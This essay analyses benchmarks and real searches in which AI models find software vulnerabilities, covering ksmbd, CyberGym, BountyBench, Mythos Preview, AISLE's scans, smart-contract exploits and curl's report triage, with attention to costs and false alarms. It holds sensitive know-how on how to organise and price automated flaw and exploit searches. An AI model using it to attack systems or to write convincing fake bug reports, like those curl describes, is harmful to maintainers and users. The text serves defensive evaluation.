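Sean Heelan, a security researcher, found a vulnerability by hand while auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He then used that vulnerability to test o3, a new model from OpenAI. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes running the model 100 times on a narrow selection of ksmbd's code and 100 times on a much larger one.

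The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory and later uses it. To spot it, a reader has to work out when a login request releases the memory and which other code might still use it. Heelan thought the flaw was moderately difficult to find, since he could explain it fully to a colleague in ten minutes.

With the narrow selection, about 3,300 lines, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. It reported no bug in 66 runs and a bug that wasn't there in 28. These counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it. With the larger selection, about 12,000 lines, o3 found the flaw once.

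While reading the output from the larger selection, Heelan found a report of a vulnerability he hadn't known about. It was another use-after-free involving the same memory, but in the code that logs a user off.

### The choice of code as a hint

Heelan wanted to select code in a way that a tool could automate. He took the code that handles one type of request, added the functions it calls directly or indirectly, to a depth of three, and included the shared code that receives requests and closes connections. A tool could easily follow these steps, but Heelan applied them to the type of request that contained the flaw, and he stopped at a depth of three because that was just enough to include everything needed to understand the flaw. A tool searching for unknown flaws would have to try every type of request and guess the depth.

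He gave o3 another hint in both conditions by telling it to look for use-after-free flaws.

With the narrower selection of code, o3 reads about a thirtieth as much text per hit as with the large selection. At 8 hits in 100 runs, it needs 12.5 runs per hit on average, each with about 27,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), or roughly 340,000 tokens in total. With the large selection, at 1 hit in 100 runs of about 100,000 tokens each, it needs 10 million. However, a tool that didn't know where the flaw was would also have to read the code for all the other types of request. With about 30 types and similar amounts of code for each, it would have to read as much as with the large selection, so most of the advantage came from knowing which part of the code to select.

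The factor of 30 is very uncertain, because one hit in 100 runs is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 5%.

### What repeated runs can and can't do

If a model has a chance q of finding a flaw in one run, its chance of finding it at least once in k independent runs is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If a single run has an 8% chance of finding a flaw, 30 independent runs have a 92% chance of finding it at least once. If the chance per run is 1%, 30 runs have only a 26% chance, and it takes about 250 runs to reach 92%. A model that usually misses a flaw in a single run can therefore still be quite likely to find it given enough runs.

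The formula applies to one flaw at a time, and it gives too high a result if q is an average over many flaws. Suppose a model has a 16% chance of finding each of half the flaws in a single run and can never find the other half. Its average hit rate is 8%, but 30 runs will find only about half of the flaws.

Thirty runs on the narrow selection would produce two or three correct reports on average, but also about eight false ones. More runs raise the chance of getting at least one correct report, but they don't change the share of reports that are correct, which was about 22% here (8 of 36). A majority vote wouldn't help either, because o3 reported no bug in most runs.

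Heelan could pick out the eight hits because he already knew the answer. Someone looking for an unknown flaw would have to check all 36 reports. For the larger selection, he puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. He recognised the new vulnerability among those reports, but he had been auditing the same code and had studied a very similar flaw, which probably helped.

A correct report may be of little use if nobody reads it carefully. Heelan realised from the new vulnerability that his proposed repair for the first one was insufficient. He went back to o3's reports on the first vulnerability and found that some contained the same mistake and others did not. He says that in theory he would have written a better repair with o3's help, but that with so many false reports he might not have read each one closely enough to notice the better repair.

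### Finding a flaw or reproducing it

Heelan varied the hint for a single flaw. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does so for 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, all of which Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found and developers had repaired. An agent has to produce an input that crashes the program before the repair but not after it. The benchmark has four levels of information:

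- At level 0, the agent gets only the code from before the repair.
- Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, typically about two dozen words on its type, cause and approximate location.
- Level 2 adds a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed.
- Level 3 adds the repair itself and the repaired code.

A two-dozen-word description nearly tripled the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4.1, from 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 to 9.4% at level 1. The stack trace and the repair each raised the rate much further.

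Many of those failures probably came from trouble building an input that triggers the flaw, and had little to do with finding it. Building such an input can be hard even for somebody who knows what is wrong. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report. For about two-thirds of the flaws, the recorded input that triggers it was longer than 100 bytes, and on those GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only around 10% of the time at level 1.

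At levels 1 to 3, the agent knows from the start that the flaw exists and roughly what it is, so these levels measure reproduction. The extra information helps the agent trigger the flaw. Only the step from level 0 to level 1 gives evidence about finding, and even there the description helps with both finding and reproducing the flaw.

At level 0, the agent may look for any flaw, but it succeeds only if the crash it triggers disappears when the recorded flaw is repaired. Finding a different flaw normally counts as a failure, so the 3.5% success rate doesn't measure the agent's chance of finding a vulnerability.

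Agents sometimes found different flaws, even when given a description of the one they were supposed to reproduce. Across the reproduction tests, 759 of their inputs crashed the repaired versions, and 35 of those still crashed the latest version of the program. After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues counted nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had existed for at least 969 days on average. Other crashes showed that an old repair had been incomplete.

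### From no information to a full report

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 vulnerabilities for which organisations had paid a bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw. They are more varied than the memory errors in CyberGym. In one, a user of the AI platform Lunary could delete another organisation's projects because the program never checked whether the user had permission.

Agents again got one of four amounts of information. The first was only the code and a running copy of the system. The second added the type of weakness, in this example "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". The third added the title of the original report, according to which the bug let someone delete any organisation's project. The fourth was the full report. An agent given only the type has to look for a missing permission check throughout the program, while one given the title knows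 which operation to examine.

| Agent | Success with no information | Success with the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40% |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% |
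| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% |

Each agent had up to three attempts per task. Together, the eight agents succeeded in 13 of 320 cases (4%) with no information and 150 of 320 (47%) with the full report.

That difference again reflects more than help with finding the flaw. Agents with the full report also got the program that would check their work and any details they needed, such as the identifier of the project to delete. But these agents had to demonstrate one particular flaw, while agents with no information could choose any recorded flaw in that version of the system.

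Agents' success rose at each step from no information to the full report. Telling agents only the weakness type raised the total bounty value of the flaws they detected from $9,700 to $18,705. The detection rate may not have doubled, because a few successes on flaws with large bounties could account for much of the increase. Bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485, and each was counted once for every agent that earned it.

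Wang and colleagues think that agents that do well with a hint also do well without one. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.1 at reproducing known flaws, and it also found more unknown ones when both models searched the same projects (22 compared with 7). They conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability, but they compared only two models. The ranking in BountyBench is much less consistent. The custom agent with GPT-4.1 came third with the full report and found nothing without it, while Codex CLI with o3 came fourth with the report and first without it. With only 40 flaws, a score of 12.5% is five successes and a score of 5% is two, so the ranking without information is mostly noise. Still, it would be unwise to choose an agent for an audit by its score on reproducing known flaws.

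### The 2026 results

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. In the easier setting, the agent got an input that crashed the program and a log of the crash, and had to repair the flaw. In the harder setting, it got only the code and build tools, and had to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. Each agent normally had 90 minutes and $10 per task.

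| Model | Repairs the flaw when given the crash | Triggers a crash from the code alone | Also repairs it | The repair also fixes the recorded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Agents that triggered a crash nearly always repaired it, so most failures came earlier. Shi and colleagues conclude that discovery is the main bottleneck, though their figures don't separate failures to find the flaw from failures to build an input that triggers it. EVMBench, a test on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain), offers some support. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains that one part of the test only requires the agent to describe the flaws it finds, and that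 EVMBench's designers also concluded that discovery is the main bottleneck.

The last two columns differ a lot. GPT-5.4's success rate is 66% if any flaw counts and 22% if only the recorded one does, so in about two-thirds of the cases where it found and repaired a flaw, the repair didn't stop the recorded crash. Shi and colleagues treat both outcomes as valid. The agents were searching old versions, so somebody may have reported the other flaws since. Some of those may also be the recorded flaw itself. A few repairs only added a check where the program crashed without fixing the underlying mistake, so an agent could have found the recorded flaw but repaired it too narrowly to stop the recorded crash. The 22% may therefore slightly understate how often GPT-5.4 found the recorded flaw.

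A test with a strong hint would have shown little of the recent progress. When given the crash, Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of flaws and Opus 4.6 repaired 84.1%. When given only the code, under the same limits, Opus 4.5 found and repaired any flaw in 19.2% of tasks and Opus 4.6 did so in 37.9%. The set of tasks grew from 615 to 920 between the two models' tests, so the comparison isn't exact, but the contrast between the two settings is large.

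A larger budget partly made up for the missing hint. Removing the spending limit raised Opus 4.6's success rate by 25 percentage points when it had only the code, but by less than 2 points when it had the crash. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 0.4% of tasks with a limit of $1 per task, 19.2% with $10, and 34.1% with no limit.

Trying again helped much less than a hint. Shi and colleagues report that agents that failed a task usually failed it again without guidance, because they tended to repeat similar mistakes. This would be expected if a given agent's hit rate were near zero for many flaws. When the researchers gave Opus 4.5 a summary of its failed attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong, a second attempt raised its success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%. Changing the agent may also help more than repeating a run. In the original CyberGym, four agents that all used GPT-4.1 had similar success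 rates, but together they reproduced almost twice as many flaws as the best one alone.

*CyberGym-E2E* says that successful agents typically began by picking out keywords from the description of the vulnerability, but agents in the harder setting weren't supposed to have a description. That passage may be left over from work on the original benchmark. If some of those agents did have a description, the figures for searching from the code alone are too high.

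### When the hint is false

Every task in CyberGym, BountyBench and *CyberGym-E2E* contains a recorded flaw, and every description of a flaw is true. These tests therefore can't show how an AI system responds when told that sound code is vulnerable. The warnings that Braz and colleagues gave human reviewers had the same limitation.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on sound code as well as vulnerable code, using 435 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and the repaired version of each. The prompt was either neutral or said that an automated security analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE" or "SAFE". Every function appeared with each label, so the labels carried no information, but the models had no way to detect this.

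The table shows the change from the neutral prompt, in percentage points, for four of the models. Some figures are calculated from differences reported in the paper.

| Model | Recall, marked vulnerable | False-alarm rate, marked vulnerable | Recall, marked safe | False-alarm rate, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16 | +20 | −12 | −12 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +9 | +6 | −18 | −19 |
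| Mistral Small 3 | −6 | −9 | +3 | +5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −9 | −8 | 0 | +3 |

When told that code was vulnerable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught more vulnerable functions, but its false alarms rose by even more. Mistral Small 3 and GPT-5.2 flagged less code when given the same hint. The effect on Mistral reversed with milder wording that said only whether the code had passed its security checks.

In nearly all cases, recall and false alarms moved together. The researchers also tried describing the code's author in flattering or unflattering terms and changing the wording of the task. Across all 48 combinations of model and wording, each extra point of recall came with an average of 0.99 points more false alarms. The added context changed how readily the models flagged code (their criterion) but left their ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code (their sensitivity) about the same.

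Shahriar and colleagues take this as evidence of bias, because a closer look at sound code shouldn't turn up more vulnerabilities. I think that goes too far. A reviewer who trusts an earlier scan should apply a looser criterion to code it marked as vulnerable, and the extra false alarms are worth accepting if the scan is usually right. The experiment does show that the label didn't help the models tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. Half of the functions were vulnerable, and precision stayed between 49% and 55%, about what random guessing would achieve.

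Such a label would do much more harm where vulnerabilities are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes are vulnerable and somebody tells Claude Sonnet 4.6 that all 1,000 are. If the figures in the table still held, it would catch one or two more vulnerabilities and raise about 200 more false alarms.

Some of the extra hits may not be real detections, because models in this experiment scored a hit for calling a vulnerable function vulnerable even if they gave the wrong reason. The researchers looked at nine vulnerable functions that GPT-5.2 had called safe until the prompt said that a distinguished security engineer had written them. GPT-5.2 named the actual flaw in two, was partly right about two more, and was clearly wrong about the other five.

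Labels affected detection more for flaws that require following the program's logic, such as a division by zero, than for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Changing the label from "SAFE" to "VULNERABLE" shifted recall by about 20 points for the first kind and 13 for the second. Presumably the models relied more on the label when the code gave them less evidence.

Instructions that contain no information about the code can have a similar effect. Adding a sentence about the benefits of avoiding false alarms lowered recall by 25 points on average. Heelan had strongly urged o3 not to report false positives, and said he had no idea whether this helped. If o3 responded as these models did, it might have found the flaw in more than 8 runs without that instruction, but also raised more false alarms.

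These results come from models that saw one function at a time, couldn't run anything and had to explain their answers in ten words. An agent that can test a suspicion might discard a false hint. This matters because *BountyBench* suggests that an agent could find more flaws by trying each recognised type of weakness in turn as a hint. There are fewer than 1,000 types, and nearly all of them would be false hints for any given program. If the agent has to trigger a flaw before reporting it, the false hints mostly waste computing time. If it only has to write a convincing report, somebody could end up reading hundreds of reports about flaws that don't exist.

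## Searching whole codebases for unknown vulnerabilities: yield and cost

An agent that searches a large program without a hint finds nothing in most of its runs. Those runs still cost money, so the cost of finding a flaw depends on both how rare flaws are and how capable the agent is.

A well-documented search of this kind used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the team's benchmarks had become too easy for the model. The team also preferred to test it on unknown flaws because a model may reproduce a published one from its training data.

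### How Anthropic divided up the code

Each run used a container with a program, its source code and no internet access. The instructions were about a paragraph long and essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model read some code, hypothesized a vulnerability, ran the program to test for it, and repeated these steps until it reported no bug or wrote a report with an input that demonstrated one.

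Many copies of a model with the same instructions tend to find the same bugs, so Carlini and colleagues told each copy to concentrate on a different file. They first had Claude rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. The copies searched the highest-rated files first. Claude's ratings therefore guided the search, whereas Heelan already knew where the flaw was when he chose the code to give o3. The ratings can be wrong, and a low-rated file that contains a flaw may never be searched.

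At the end, another copy of the model read each report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting. This step removes trivial bugs as well as imaginary ones, so the output leaves out some real bugs the model found.

The researchers concentrated on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them automatically. They had not yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and all 112 bugs that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real. As in DARPA's contest, this precision comes largely from requiring a crash, so it may not extend to other kinds of flaws.

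As a final check, Anthropic hired security contractors to validate reports before sending them to maintainers. By April the contractors had reviewed 198 reports. Their severity rating matched the model's in 89% of cases and was within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from these results that there were over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. But the contractors received the most severe findings first, so the 198 were not a random sample.

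### A $50 find in a $20,000 search

The oldest flaw the team had found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD that together cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

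In hindsight, we know which file to search and which run will find the flaw. If someone knew only the right file, and each $50 run on it had a one-in-five chance of finding the flaw, they would need five runs on average, costing $250. Someone who didn't know the file would also have to pay for runs on other files.

The search also produced several dozen other findings, so charging the whole $20,000 to one flaw would be just as misleading. If there were between 30 and 60 findings and all were real, the average cost would be roughly $300 to $700 each. The search therefore cost up to $20,000 per flaw as serious as the OpenBSD crash, or a few hundred dollars per finding of any kind.

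The team spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg and found several important vulnerabilities, three of which the developers had fixed by April. One of the flaws had gone undetected through 16 years of review and fuzzing, although Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical. These figures appear to cover only the cost of running the model, not the contractors' time.

### Small models shown the right function

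Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort argued that much of this work didn't need such a powerful model. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose own AI system finds and repairs vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes giving eight small or cheap models the code containing two of the best-known vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. Each model got the relevant function and some context, and answered in a single reply without tools.

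One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The code copied data from the network into a fixed amount of space without checking that it would fit. All eight models found the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD bug was much harder. Only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, explained it fully, and a second, Kimi K2, explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had identified the FreeBSD flaw, called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider "wraparound", in which a number passes its maximum and restarts from its minimum. Most of the models failed even though they had the right function and, it seems, a strong clue, since the OpenBSD bug depends on this kind of arithmetic.

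Fort concluded that the advantage comes from the system around the model, which selects the code and checks the reports, and that many models could do the rest of the work.

A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability after the FreeBSD function had its repair. Fort responded with a fair test, giving both versions of the function to the models three times each. Six models completed all the runs:

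| Model | Runs that found the flaw | Runs that reported a flaw in the repaired function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

A report was therefore only 1.5 times as likely on the vulnerable function as on the repaired one. If one function in 1,000 contained such a flaw and the same rates applied, about one report in 670 would be right. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because most functions look much less like a vulnerable function than its repaired version does. But the perfect recall in the first test is weak evidence of skill, because three of the six models would have scored the same by always answering "vulnerable".

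GPT-OSS-120b did better, but a model with a false-alarm rate as high as 60% could still give three correct answers. In another of Fort's tests, it wrongly flagged as critical a short piece of safe code that resembles an SQL injection.

Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of AISLE's test, objected to the false positives and the choice of code. One compared the Mythos search to finding a needle in a haystack, and AISLE's test to finding one next to two pieces of straw. The FreeBSD kernel has about 7.5 million lines in 35,000 files. The file with the flaw has 1,653 lines, so selecting it narrows the search about 4,500-fold, and selecting the right function narrows it further.

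Fort listed this limitation himself and called his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He answered that a good system also narrows the search before a model looks for flaws, as Anthropic's did by ranking files. That is true, but Anthropic's system had to rank the files without knowing where the flaws were, and it ranked only whole files.

### A whole kernel for under $100

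In *System Over Model*, Fort then tried the search without choosing the code by hand. He built a simple scanner that goes through every file in three stages. First, a cheap model describes what the file does and where it takes in outside data. In a second request, the model uses that description to look for flaws. It then tries to reject each finding in several rounds of checks, during which it can search the rest of the code for specific text but can't run anything.

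Fort first ran the scanner with six models on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, before and after its repair. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and reported it in the repaired file in 1 of 18. A report was 13 times as likely on the vulnerable version, up from 1.5 times in the earlier test. The two tests had only three models in common, but one of them, GPT-OSS-20b, went from three false reports in three runs to none. The extra checks seem to have removed many more false alarms than correct reports. However, Fort counted only reports related to that flaw, so the result doesn't show how many other false alarms the scanner raised in the file's 1,653 lines.

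Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. He ranked them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with AI coding assistants. Some were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, which Fort describes as a missing fix from 2017, and the security team was investigating a memory error about 26 years old.

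This partly answers the objection about the choice of code, because a cheap model found previously unfixed bugs in a whole kernel. But it doesn't show that the scanner would have led anyone to Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw. That flaw would have had to pass the checks and rank among the top 40 of several hundred findings, and Fort doesn't say where it would have ranked.

According to Fort, the FreeBSD scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and the tests together cost under $100 in computing. The human work probably cost much more. If a researcher paid $100 an hour took an hour to check each finding, checking the top 40 would cost $4,000 and checking 300 would cost $30,000. When the scanner is cheap, the cost per vulnerability found depends almost entirely on how many false reports people have to read.

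### What each side's evidence supports

AISLE's evidence shows that a model doesn't have to be as capable as Mythos to recognise a fairly simple flaw when given the relevant function, and that a cheap scan can find some real bugs. It doesn't show that small models would match Mythos in a full search, and the OpenBSD results suggest that most of them wouldn't on subtle flaws.

Anthropic's evidence shows that its system can find old, well-hidden flaws in code that people had searched many times, but not how much of that success comes from the model. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, Carlini and colleagues ran several Claude models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused at most about 275 mild crashes, while Mythos Preview caused 595 mild crashes and some more serious ones. The model therefore made a large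 difference when the procedure was the same, but the test compared Mythos only with two other strong models, at one run each. AISLE argues that running a cheaper model many more times could make up for its weaknesses, and testing that would require giving both models the same budget.

AISLE and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the answer. AISLE's product is more valuable if the surrounding system matters most, and *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, which AISLE published, uses the test on isolated functions as a selling point. On a separate page, AISLE counts three recent FreeBSD security advisories for itself and three for Anthropic. That is good evidence that AISLE can find real flaws without Mythos, but not that small models are enough, because AISLE's commercial system uses a range of models. Anthropic sells access to its models and chose which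 Mythos findings to publicise.

### What 2,849 smart contracts cost to search

An Anthropic study published in December 2025 gives a much clearer account of costs because it reports the number of targets, the total spending and the number of finds. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on smart contracts, where a flaw can let an attacker take money directly. An agent succeeded if its attack made at least a set minimum profit on a simulated copy of the blockchain, so a program could check every result.

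The first test used 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. With eight attempts each, ten models together broke 207 of them (51%). Claude Opus 4.5 broke 13 of the 20 contracts robbed after June 2025, which it is unlikely to have seen in training.

The researchers then tested the models on contracts with no known vulnerability. They started with 9.4 million recent contracts on one blockchain and kept tokens of a standard type that had public source code, trades in the past month, and at least $1,000 available to trade. This left 2,849 contracts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each searched every contract once, and each found two new vulnerabilities, apparently the same two.

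The GPT-5 search cost $3,476 in total:

- Cost per contract scanned: $3,476 / 2,849 = $1.22
- Cost per find: $3,476 / 2 = $1,738

In general, if a run costs c, a share p of the targets contains a flaw, and a run on a flawed target succeeds with probability q, then

cost per find = c / (p × q)

On a benchmark where every contract has a flaw (p = 1) and half the runs succeed (q = 0.5), runs at $1.22 each would cost $2.44 per find. The real search cost about 700 times as much per find. The experiment can't separate the effect of rarer flaws from the effect of flaws that are harder to exploit, because its result gives only p × q, which is 2 in 2,849. There were about four vulnerable contracts if GPT-5 could exploit half of them, or about forty if it could exploit one in twenty.

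The overlap between the two agents' findings is inconclusive, because the agents used the same tools and instructions and probably missed many of the same flaws.

The long-run cost per find is also very uncertain, from about $500 to $14,000, because there were only two finds. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such a search can already make a profit, since the two attacks would have brought in $3,694. That is only $218 more than the search cost, and the search would have lost money with only one find.

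Both flaws were new to the researchers, and other people soon confirmed them in practice. A real attacker exploited one four days after the agents found it, and an anonymous rescuer recovered the money exposed by the other.

Searching all 9.4 million contracts at $1.22 each would have cost about $11.5 million, so the choice of which to search mattered a great deal. The researchers think better filters would further lower the cost per flaw found, though filtering also misses any flaws in the excluded contracts.

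| Search | Size | Computing cost | Finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, Mythos Preview | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | One critical flaw, several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg, Mythos Preview | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 | Several important flaws |
| FreeBSD kernel, GPT-5.4-nano | 35,000 files | Under $100, with other work | A few real bugs, one confirmed by a maintainer when Fort wrote |
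| Smart contracts, GPT-5 | 2,849 contracts | $3,476 | Two exploitable flaws |

The last column counts different things in different rows, so dividing cost by finds wouldn't produce a fair ranking. DARPA's figure of $152 per task is even less comparable, since it also covers repairs and planted flaws.

### Confirmed, rejected and duplicate findings by November 2026

Anthropic kept searching open-source software after April under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives results for more than 1,000 projects up to 22 May. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the programme's public totals from the same day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them to 2 November. The later totals also include findings from other Claude models.

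| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Rejected | 165 | 367 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The review figures for May include only findings that the model had rated high or critical, so the two confirmation rates aren't directly comparable.

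A rate of 94% is impressive for a search of this size, especially since outside firms did nearly all the reviewing, but it covers only the sixth of the candidates that had been reviewed. The firms gave priority to findings with high severity ratings, which may also have had the best evidence, so the rate could easily be lower among the rest. Anthropic warns that the findings it reported without outside review may include false positives.

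The rate also doesn't measure how many *new* vulnerabilities the search found. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a confirmed finding can be a duplicate, or a real bug that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The number of reported findings was lower in November than in October because Anthropic discovered that many were duplicates of its other findings and withdrew some others. Giving each copy of the model a different file evidently didn't prevent duplicates. The headline figures don't include a count of them.

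Some findings were already known when maintainers received them. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, cites an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity (2026) counted 18 published findings that developers had patched before the report arrived, in a later VulnCheck analysis titled *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

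Garrity also doubts the confirmation rate, because Anthropic's public record at the time listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. But a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily false, since Anthropic withdraws entries that duplicate a known problem or that are replaced by a new entry after somebody edits their details. The low number of fixes may only mean that maintainers haven't got to the other findings yet.

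His claim about severity is better supported. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's figures from May also support his claim. Of the 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 62% at that level, well below the rate suggested by the 198 reports in April. The November dashboard again shows 88% exact agreement between Claude and the outside firms, but only for 1,868 findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. Findings that a firm had downgraded were probably less likely to be included.

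The yield also varies between projects. Garrity cites Stenberg's account of five Mythos findings in curl, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. If 94% of findings were right in every project, three or more out of five would be false less than once in 500 times. One likely explanation is that curl had fewer real flaws left to find, because several AI tools, including AISLE's, had already searched it.

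Results from companies that searched their own code are harder to check, but the developers' fixes provide a different kind of confirmation. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the 271 are presumably real, because developers rarely fix flaws that don't exist. Anthropic did not report how much effort went into each search, which makes the comparison less informative about the two models.

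Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Some secrecy is unavoidable while the flaws remain unpatched. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. This will later prove that Anthropic had the report at the time, but not that the report was correct.

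The programme has therefore found between 629 vulnerabilities, if only patched ones count, and tens of thousands, if most of the unreviewed candidates are real. The dashboard doesn't give the number of runs or their cost, so nobody outside Anthropic could work out the cost per vulnerability, even with an agreed count.

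## False alarms and the people who must check them

No matter who runs an AI search of open-source software, the project's maintainers have to decide which findings are real. The best record of that work comes from curl, the download tool, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the security reports the project receives.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project checks security reports. Seven experienced maintainers shared the work. Assessing one report took from a few hours to several days and usually involved more than one of them. curl was then getting three or four reports a week, most of which did not describe a security problem.

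### From invented reports to accurate ones

curl had paid a bounty for valid reports since 2019. By 2025, language models had made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. Slides for a talk, Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), show one that cites a function curl doesn't contain, a made-up debugging session and a crash that never happens.

Stenberg first tried to discourage such reports. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying bounties. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the money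 gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

The invented reports then nearly disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the rate at about double that of 2025, which was itself more than double the rate of earlier years. The share that proved to be vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, at least as high as in 2024, before AI-written reports became common. More of the other reports also described real bugs.

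It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty, because the models were getting better at the same time. Stenberg informally polled other maintainers, and people from 27 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had seen the same trend. They presumably didn't all end a bounty that winter, so better models probably explain most of the improvement.

If the share of reports that identify real vulnerabilities stays at 15%, more reports mean more wasted checking. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). At 15%, seven reports a week would include about one vulnerability. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April 2026, curl had seven reports and one confirmed vulnerability in one week that month.

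curl stopped handling vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August so that the maintainers could rest, as OpenNET's *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях* explains. For several days in October about ten new reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. If each took only four hours to assess, ten a day would keep five people busy full-time.

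### What the AI tools found in curl

The yield of these searches varied a lot, but some were very useful to curl. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits AISLE with 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other person or group has found.

| Search, 2026 | Findings | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reports, one week in April | 7 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 |
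| A security engineer working with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 |
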